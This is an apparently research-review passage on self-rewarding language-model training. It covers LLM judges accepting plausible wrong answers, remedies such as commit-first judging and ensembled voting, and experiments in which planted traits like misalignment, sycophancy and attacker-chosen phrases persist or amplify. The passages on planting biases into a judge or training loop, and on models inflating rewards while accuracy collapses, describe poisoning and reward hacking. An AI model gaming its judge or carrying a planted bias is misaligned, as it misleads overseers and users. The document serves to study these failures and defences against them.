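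When Gemma 3 12B served as both policy and judge, three of five runs inflated, with false-positive rates rising from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no inflation, although all five differed only in their random seed. A developer who tried the loop once could therefore have seen no inflation and concluded that it was safe.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The next version required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer in both versions.

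If the judge's answer is independent of the policy's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate then can't exceed $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of those problems the judge solves correctly. Qwen3-4B solved about 93 per cent, which puts the limit near 0.07. Under the first instruction the false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its supposedly separate solution.

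The method also worked as a training reward. In three runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed flat in these runs too.

The judge had a large advantage in these tests because it solved 93 per cent of the problems, while the suppressed policy solved about a fifth. That advantage would be smaller over a policy working at its full ability. Zhou found that the judge's ability also mattered on programming problems, where a judge picked the best of 16 programs and Zhou measured how far its verdicts exceeded the true pass rate. When the judge committed to its own solution first, this gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong.

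In the Gemma runs, the judge that answered first was Qwen3-4B, so the remedy turned the loop into training with an outside judge. The remedy prevented inflation in all three runs that used it, but one of the three random seeds hadn't produced inflation under self-judging either.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the same remedy using a search, without training any model. The search kept the highest-scoring of many small Python programs. Half the score came from visible tests and half from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. On a task about merging number ranges, 90 and then 93 of 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Making the judge write its own solution first cut both counts to zero.

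On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. The number of highly scored faulty programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden checks as the judge's faulty solution, although the score was 0.99.

Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, proposes asking the judge to solve each task beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. Opus solved the first task in only one of three such attempts, so the perfect result there may be partly due to luck. It never solved the second. The evidence covers four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start.

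### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also reward itself without acting as a judge. It answers the same question several times, and answers that agree earn a reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, which Tan, Yuan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two versions of this method. Under majority vote, an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common result and 0 otherwise. Under the frequency reward, an answer's reward is the fraction of all the answers with the same result.

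The paper defines three measures of what can go wrong. For a group of $G$ answers, let $r_i$ be the reward that answer $i$ receives in training, $r_i^*$ the reward it deserves (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the model's own votes alone would give it. The first measure is reward error, which the paper calls the noise rate:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|.$$

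The second, the self-feedback bias rate, measures how closely the reward follows the model's own votes:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|.$$

The third, the symmetry bias rate, shows whether errors fall more heavily on right or wrong answers. Let $FN$ be the total reward that right answers fail to get, $FP$ the total that wrong answers get undeservedly and $a$ the share of answers that are right. Then

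$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{FN}{FP} - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This value would be zero if errors were equally common on right and wrong answers. A negative value means wrong answers are getting too much reward.

When the majority is wrong, the frequency reward does less harm than majority vote. If five of eight answers share a wrong result, two are right and one has a different wrong result, majority vote gives the five 1 when they should get 0, gives the two right ones 0 when they should get 1, and correctly gives the last 0. The average reward error is $7/8 = 0.875$. The frequency reward gives the five 0.625 each, the two right ones 0.25 each and the last 0.125. The errors total $5 \times 0.625 + 2 \times 0.75 + 0.125 = 4.75$, an average of about 0.59 per answer.

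The self-feedback measure is 1 in both cases because the model's own votes set every reward. An answer key would have changed seven of the eight majority-vote rewards and reduced the measure to 0.125.

The symmetry measure is less intuitive. Under majority vote it is $2/5 - 2/6$, or about +0.07, even though most of the wrong rewards went to wrong answers, because both right answers were misjudged but only five of the six wrong ones were. If we add a second question on which six of eight answers are right, the vote makes no mistakes on it, but half of all the answers are now right and the measure falls to $2/5 - 1 = -0.6$. The tilt towards wrong answers shows up only across questions, because on any single question majority vote either rewards every answer correctly or rewards a mistake.

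To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards by controlled amounts. More error slowed learning, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. If this carries over to planted biases, a bonus for a favoured phrase would do more harm than an equal penalty on a disfavoured one.

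They then corrected the rewards in an ordinary majority-vote loop. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6 per cent. Correcting 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6, 75.4, 83.1 and 96.0 per cent. Giving right answers all the rewards they had missed raised it to 74.8 per cent. Undeserved rewards were more common than missed ones in this loop, so, unlike the controlled experiment, this test didn't compare equal numbers of mistakes.

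### Two models voting together

One proposed remedy is reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER). Two copies of a model answer each question eight times, and their combined votes determine the reward. The method gives more weight to majority vote when the copies are confident and to answer frequency when they are not, and it leaves some answers out of training. Each copy trains on different questions so that the two become less alike. After training, the researchers merge them into one model.

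The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition problems, all after training on the same questions.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of eight attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Language-model judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
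| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training on correct answers. Judge-based training, the method closest to the original self-rewarding loop, roughly halved the model's accuracy, though on the synthetic arithmetic it raised accuracy from 41.5 to 48.3 per cent. All the methods that trained without correct answers reduced the model's chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, which suggests that they narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

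Most of the benefit came from having more than one voter. On the arithmetic problems, pooling the votes of several copies raised the score of majority-vote training from 57.4 to 67.6 per cent, and the rest of the method added 3.9 points. In the competition experiment, the pooled vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy at the start, 4.9 points more accurate two-fifths of the way through, and 2.1 points more accurate at the end.

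The ensemble's long-run stability matters because ordinary voting eventually fails. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that He and colleagues trained by majority vote first kept pace with training on correct answers, then got worse while its reward kept rising. The decline came at about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they could find. Tan and colleagues report steady improvement for RLER from 8,000 to about a million training examples, although they didn't run it under the same conditions.

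More samples alone don't make a majority vote reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less common one. More samples reduce only the second kind of error. If a model gives the right answer 55 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 38 per cent of the time with nine samples and about 16 per cent of the time with 101. If an attacker has made the wrong answer the 55 per cent favourite, extra samples make it more likely to win.

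### Why solvers can correct each other and judges may not

Zhou's panel of judges was more varied than RLER's ensemble, since its models came from three companies while RLER's were copies that started with identical weights. Yet RLER's ensemble improved training and Zhou's panel failed, because the models in each had to agree on different things.

Each copy in RLER had to produce an answer, so two copies could reward the same mistake only if both made it. Suppose two solvers are each wrong on 30 per cent of problems, independently, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the same ten numbers. They will give the same wrong answer on only 0.9 per cent of problems. If they have inherited the same misconception, they could do so on as many as 30 per cent, which is why RLER needs its copies to diverge.

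A panel of judges looks at one finished answer and decides whether it seems right. The policy can make every judge more likely to say yes by making the answer more plausible. Zhou proves that if each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is the panel, under any voting rule where an extra yes vote can only help the answer. Requiring unanimity makes acceptance rarer but still rewards the policy for making answers more plausible.

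A judge that has to answer the problem itself before grading a response acts as a solver again. That explains how a single small model could do better than a panel containing larger ones.

### Known answers on one prompt in a hundred

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a self-judging loop in which the policy could write out its reasoning. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, slightly below the accuracy achieved by training on the answer key.

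With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that theirs was the only logical conclusion. Zhou's ceiling allows a gap of only 10 points at 90 per cent accuracy, but that limit holds only if training leaves accuracy unchanged. Here accuracy fell, which made room for a larger gap. The high-accuracy controls may therefore show only that short training was safe.

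Shared weights don't seem to have been essential. During the early rise, a frozen judge did about as well as one that changed with the policy. Accuracy also began to fall under some frozen judges from other developers. Averaging the verdicts of four models, including the policy, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse.

Including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of questions prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when this was done for 10 per cent of questions and fell only slightly at 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

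Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may also have helped. Suppose the judge has begun to approve of nearly everything and gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. Their logarithms differ by 0.01. On a question where the judge can see the correct answer, it might give a right answer 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6, which is about 450 times as large. Unlike standard GRPO, this training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation within each group, so the 1 per cent of questions with known answers could outweigh the other 99 per cent. A loop that rescales its rewards, or uses only the order of the answers as DPO does, might need more known answers for the same protection.

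It also matters which questions are given known answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), giving known answers to selected questions on which the majority vote was wrong substantially reduced collapse. But the most successful way of selecting them required already knowing the correct answers, so the result shows what is possible more than what a developer could do in practice.

### Planted biases where no answer can be checked

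All these remedies depend on mathematical problems having answers that can be matched. Making the judge answer first is probably a strong defence against a planted phrase in a mathematics loop, because the phrase can't make a wrong number match the judge's answer. Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice about a sticking door, have no single correct wording to match. Zhou leaves such tasks to future work and suggests that the judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead.

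If the judge writes a rubric before reading an answer, a trigger in that answer can't affect the rubric. The trigger could still act when the judge reads the answer to apply the rubric. Narrow criteria would limit its effect, because "mentions sealing the bare wood" is harder to misjudge than "gives expert advice". If the poison is an opinion, such as a belief that one brand of sealant is best, the judge would write that opinion into the rubric.

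Evidence on judges' preference for their own answers supports this distinction between wording and opinion. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers to questions about long texts. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made it less likely to pick that answer when it was wrong. When the judge paraphrased the rival answer, so that both were in its own style, its preference for its own wrong answers returned. Because it could no longer tell the answers apart by style, the judge chose the one it agreed with. Rewording might similarly remove a planted phrase but not a planted opinion.

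Ensembles might do better against a planted bias than against a natural one. Zhou's panel failed because judges from different companies accepted the same plausible mistakes, but there is no reason to expect those judges to share a bias toward an attacker's rare phrase. If one of three judges adds a full point for the phrase, averaging the scores cuts the bonus to a third of a point, and taking the lowest score will usually remove it. As with model merging, this protection requires models that the attacker hasn't poisoned, so two copies of one poisoned model, as in RLER, would not provide it. Open-ended answers also rarely match word for word, so a panel would have to judge them, which would make it vulnerable to plausible mistakes again.

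Trusted labels (known correct answers) can expose a planted phrase only when it appears in a model's answer to a labelled prompt. In a round of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, if one answer per thousand contains the phrase and 1 per cent of prompts are labelled, on average only 0.2 answers would have both the phrase and a label. Once the phrase had spread to half the answers, about 100 would, so the labels are likely to expose it only after it has spread. As with Kimi K2's checkable tasks, the labels also have to cover the right subject, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose the questions that would reveal it.

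*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a deliberate attack on a majority-vote loop. The researchers mixed harmful prompts into a model's training questions. They report that this could amplify either safe or harmful behaviour, and that one set of prompts did not make a small Qwen model more harmful. They changed only the questions, so the reward still came from the model's own most common answers.

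## Traits followed through repeated finetuning

Opinions and tones of voice have no correct answer to check against, so researchers have to score their strength to see whether they grow over repeated training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this for seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model a trait, trained it on its own outputs round after round, and found that the trait usually held steady or faded. Traits grew reliably only when preference training continued from the previous round's model.

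### Seven traits and how the researchers scored them

The seven traits are bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), lucky (superstitious optimism), NVIDIA bear (pessimism about the chipmaker's shares), misalignment (taught through risky financial advice), hopelessness, sycophancy and misanthropy. For example, when a user complains of having too little time, a model with the lucky trait promises that a golden thread will guide them.

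The researchers planted each trait by training a model on a small set of example answers written by another language model. After each round, the model answered 12 questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o-mini gave each one. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for 75, 0.3 for 80 and 0.2 for 70 would give a score of about 75.6.

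Let $s(M)$ be the trait score of model $M$, $M_{\text{seed}}$ the model with the freshly planted trait and $M_j$ the model after round $j$. Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification if

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\,[\,s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\,] \geq 15.$$

The 15-point margin keeps the grader's noise from counting as growth, and waiting until round four excludes brief early rises. A trait that starts above 85 can't meet the definition, even if it becomes firmly established. Like $f_t$, the scores measure only what the model writes, not whether it came to prefer the trait when judging.

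### When every round restarts

In the supervised finetuning runs, each round trained the initial model afresh on the previous model's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas, so a trait could pass between rounds only through the text. Traits mostly held steady or decayed. With enough data, bliss held steady for at least 20 rounds in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and trained on 30 or 40 answers per round. When they planted it with 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

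The researchers reran the cases of growth with new random seeds to see whether the growth would recur. When they kept the same seeded model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 reruns. When they also replanted the trait, it grew in 1 of 170. Hopelessness alone accounted for 36 of the 43 cases, from only 60 reruns. The second figure may understate how often growth recurs, because replanting often failed. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples could move the seeded model past a score of 40, and two more could take it past 80, so a slightly unlucky replanting left no trait to grow.

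Synthetic-document training, in which the models continued short openings into free-form documents to roughly imitate pretraining on web text, gave similar results. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials covering bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear. In the clearest examples, it grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50, although some cases recurred under other batch sizes and learning rates.

A trait may remain in a model's weights after it fades from the model's answers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each copy wrote number sequences, and a filter removed anything containing words. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the previous model's numbers and wrote the next set. When asked about choosing an animal, the three planted models mentioned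 owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent after one round and 21.1 per cent after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved from the original's toward those of the planted models. At one late layer, more than half of that movement remained after ten rounds. When they removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the tenth-round models stopped mentioning owls, but the movement remained on every question. Adding a tenth-round model's displacement to the activations of the original model made that model mention owls, even without the prompt.

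A developer who tested only the answers in one setting could therefore conclude too early that a trait was gone. But the internal test needed the planted models for comparison, and a developer looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have them. The decay rates also come from favourable cases, because the researchers chose two of the three lines for how much of their output passed the filter. In another line, where very little passed, the trait was gone after the first round.

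### When preference training continues

Roe and colleagues' DPO runs used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and four of the traits. They planted each trait with 100 preference pairs, in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one came from the initial model. Each later round had three steps:

1. Sample the chosen answers from the previous round's model, $M_{j-1}$.
2. Sample the rejected answers to the same prompts from the initial model, $M_0$.
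3. Train $M_{j-1}$ on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of $M_{j-1}$ as the reference model. The result is $M_j$.

Bliss grew strongly under this procedure, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Lucky grew in most settings. Seeding had barely raised the scores, so the traits grew from close to the initial model's level, and testing the seeded model might not have revealed them.

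The first step trains the new model to imitate whatever the previous model did. The second step turns any difference between the previous model and the initial model into a preference. This contrast persists because the rejected answers still lack the trait even after the chosen answers have become full of it. The third step adds new training to the old, and the reference model is updated too, so nothing pulls the policy back toward the initial model.

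In a second version, the researchers changed only the third step, so that each round trained the *initial* model and also used it as the reference. The growth mostly disappeared. Scores rose only when the researchers combined a constant learning rate with a much larger set of pairs, and even then they rose slightly and stopped after the second round.

A calculation, which is not from the paper, helps to explain the difference. With unlimited pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the reward implied by the model equals the logarithm of $\pi_{j-1}(y)/\pi_0(y)$, the ratio of the two probabilities of writing answer $y$. The best new policy is then

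$$\pi_j(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model that begins the round and $\beta$ is the penalty weight, as in the DPO loss. Let $D_j$ be how far the log-odds of showing the trait have risen above the initial model's. Continuing gives $D_j = (1 + 1/\beta)D_{j-1}$, and restarting gives $D_j = D_{j-1}/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rise would grow elevenfold each round when continuing and tenfold when restarting, so restarting would offer almost no protection.

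But training stopped far short of that optimum. In the main runs, each round was a single pass over at most 160 pairs at a low learning rate. If a round adds only half of the existing rise in a trait's frequency, continuing from the current model multiplies the rise by 1.5, while restarting from the initial model halves it. The table starts with a trait that appears in 5 per cent of the initial model's answers and 7.3 per cent of the seeded model's.

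| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the last model (%) | 7.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 16.9 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Restarting from the initial model (%) | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

If this explanation is right, restarting protects a model only while each round's training is too weak to reproduce the trait's whole previous rise. The slight growth in the more heavily trained runs fits this explanation, although the calculation doesn't explain why the growth stopped so soon. This procedure rewards any increase over the initial model, so unlike the loop in the earlier threshold calculation, it has no starting frequency below which the trait dies out.

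Traits grew reliably only when training continued from the last model and preference pairs kept pushing it in the same direction. Continuing synthetic-document training from the last model, without preference pairs, produced no growth. In supervised finetuning, hopelessness grew in some runs and collapsed in others, whether training continued from the last model or restarted.

### The cost in coherence

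When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse. In one supervised run, the lucky model reached almost the maximum score by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Hopelessness turned into repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues suggest that this decline in quality acts as a natural limit, because a model that writes nonsense is easy to notice and of little use.

This limit was weaker in the DPO runs, where coherence scores usually stayed fairly high as the trait grew, although the bliss model's sentences shrank to short, repetitive fragments. The variety of plausible next words at first increased along with the trait, so the model wasn't just falling back on a few stock answers. Variety and coherence both dropped sharply only in three of the most aggressive runs, which used a low $\beta$ and many pairs. Some sycophantic models from supervised finetuning also stayed fluent while encouraging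 users to stop taking medication or skip surgery, which is worse than an obvious breakdown.

Other evidence suggests that a trait can grow independently of a collapse in the model's quality. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that a right-leaning political bias in GPT-2, an early language model, increased over rounds of self-training even when measures to limit the collapse worked. It also linked the increase in bias and the loss of quality to different sets of neurons.

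A planted phrase would probably reduce coherence less than a whole persona would, because a brand name can appear in every answer and leave the advice intact, whereas bliss affects every sentence. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the word "AI" spread to all the answers, even as the answers improved according to a separate judge.

### Which judges would act like this rule

In the DPO runs, the researchers always marked the newest model's answer as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, without using a judge or considering what the answers contained. This was meant to represent users who consistently prefer a company's latest model. The rule keeps choosing the newest model's answer however extreme a trait becomes, though the researchers note that real users might stop preferring the trait at that point.

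Loops that use implicit rewards come closest to the rule. DICE's reward compares the current model with the previous one, while the reward implied by the rule compares it with the initial model. Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, which is closer still to the rule's comparison, and the lucky trait again grew reliably. But DICE draws both answers in a pair from the current model, so if every answer comes to have the trait, the two answers no longer differ in it.

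A judge that overrates its own writing could also act like the rule if it had to choose between its new answers and old ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the growth of self-bias in their experiments mainly to answers that had stopped improving while the model kept raising the scores it gave them. If the same happens in training, a self-judge would act most like the rule after its answers had stopped improving. It has less opportunity to do so in the ordinary loop, because the candidates all come from the same model and none is newer than the others. Temporal Self-Rewarding can pair newer answers with older ones, but its judge would still have to score the newer answers higher.

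A rubric judge whose standards stay fixed should instead mark down an answer about golden threads when the user asked for help with a timetable, so the pairs would begin to train against the trait as it became disruptive. A judge that compares answers with its own worked solution, or with a known correct one, would ignore the trait as long as it didn't affect correctness. A judge with a planted bonus for the trait would act like the rule on that one feature, provided the bonus outweighed any loss of quality and some answers still lacked the trait.

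The judge's criteria can make a large difference even when training continues from the last model. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own answers, which a separate, fixed language model ranked for helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer. Adding a sentence to the judge's prompt that asked for concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but demanding very short answers made the model much less helpful. No one appears to have repeated Roe and colleagues' continuing runs with the model judging its own pairs.

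### The case for amplification from iterated learning

Ren and colleagues are more pessimistic about repeated self-training in general. They argue that it inevitably amplifies a model's existing biases unless something filters the data. They base this on iterated learning, a theory first developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, set out the original theorem. Every learner has the same prior $p(h)$, its belief in each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data, and the same view of how likely each hypothesis makes the data, $p(d|h)$. A learner receives data from its predecessor and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

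$$p(h|d) \propto p(d|h)\,p(h).$$

Each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated beliefs and uses it to produce data for the next learner. After enough generations, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of the starting data.

This version, in which each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, predicts a return to the prior rather than amplification. Ren and colleagues get amplification by having each learner pick the most probable hypothesis. If the prior gives one hypothesis 60 per cent and its rival 40, learners who pick at random end up choosing them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Picking the most probable should eventually leave every learner with the same hypothesis, though the theorem guarantees only a local peak of the prior. The theorem also assumes enough data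 in each generation and treats any filter as a strict list of permitted hypotheses. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that self-rewarding training doesn't directly fit these assumptions, because the model passes on evaluations as well as examples.

The theorem's prediction for a planted trait depends on whether the trait belongs to the prior or to the data. If training restarts from a clean model, the trait belongs to the data, so the theorem predicts that it will disappear.

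That can take a long time. In an invented example, each learner assumes that a certain phrase appears in either 90 or 10 per cent of answers, and gives the 90 per cent rate a prior probability of 5 per cent. An attacker makes the first model use the phrase in 90 per cent of its answers. Each later learner sees some of its predecessor's answers, updates its beliefs, and picks one of the two rates at random according to those beliefs. If each learner sees one answer, the chance that the tenth still has the habit is back to 5 per cent. With three answers it is 13 per cent, and with five it is 51 per cent. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that traits lasted better when each round trained on more text. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved that for discrete sets of languages, slightly lengthening every training session can preserve the starting language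 indefinitely.

When each round finetunes the previous round's model, the learner already has the trait. The theorem no longer applies because it assumes a fresh learner with the original prior, and Bayes' rule gives no general reason to expect the trait to grow. When a Bayesian learner updates on an answer drawn from its own beliefs, those beliefs stay the same on average. They may drift to certainty over many updates, but a habit that starts with a 30 per cent probability would take over in 30 per cent of runs and vanish in the other 70 per cent. Steady growth requires something that consistently favours the trait, as the preference pairs did in the DPO runs.

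Roe and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the theory less than their headline suggests, because the researchers planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked. If learners return to their prior, as the theory holds, such traits should fade after restarts.

### Tests of the prior

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models over ten rounds, starting each round from the same base model. (These are not the Guo and colleagues who planted a trigger through crafted prompts.) Without any filter, irregular English verb forms became 43 per cent rarer, which the researchers attribute to the models' bias toward simple patterns. The least common sentence constructions disappeared first. A rare planted phrase might also disappear quickly if nothing selected for it.

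They also compared two sets of starting text, one natural and one artificially regular. On a measure of how consistently the Llama model's sentence forms matched their meanings, the scores began at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had forgotten its starting data and returned to its prior. The convergence is suggestive, but both scores had been falling since the third round, so both runs may simply have been degrading. Both scores had risen at first, and the researchers note that Ren and colleagues' account of steady amplification doesn't predict a rise followed by a fall. They describe the link between finetuning and Bayesian learning as a structural analogy, not a mathematical equivalence.

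An attacker can also plant a bias in the prior itself. Ren and colleagues did something close to this with a puzzle in which language models infer which objects turn on a light. They named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the models more inclined to label that object "off". They used the same instructions in every round, and the bias grew over the rounds. When the evidence was weak, the models became almost certain to label the object "off" at five of the six bias strengths they tried.

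Filtering improved the models' answers but did not remove this bias. In another version of the puzzle, an older GPT-3.5 model that learned only from its own outputs produced final rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. When an external program checked each rule, the average was 7.7. But the share of runs that ended with the screen labelled "off" rose from 70 to 80 per cent, because rules with and without that label fitted the examples equally well. The researchers wanted this bias to grow. The judging prompt in a self-rewarding loop is in a similar position to these instructions. If an attacker alters it, restarting the model each round would not remove the alteration.

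A bias in the starting weights also returns with every restart. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked a bias that nobody had planted, the association of occupations with gender, in a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model first on human-written biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself, either continuing from the previous round's model or restarting from the starting weights. The model wrote each biography from the opening of a real one or from three complete examples. The table shows the gap between how well the final classifier recognised men's and women's occupations, with higher numbers meaning a larger gap.

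| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real openings, continuing | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Real openings, restarting | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Three examples, continuing | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Three examples, restarting | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap widened in all four series, including the two that restarted. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continuing makes the growth stronger and steadier. The runs with real openings support that, but in the runs with three examples the gap ended higher after restarting. In those runs, the continuing model had lost much of its general ability by the fifth round, scoring 24.6 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. Its smaller gap may therefore reflect its decline as a classifier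 more than any gain in fairness.
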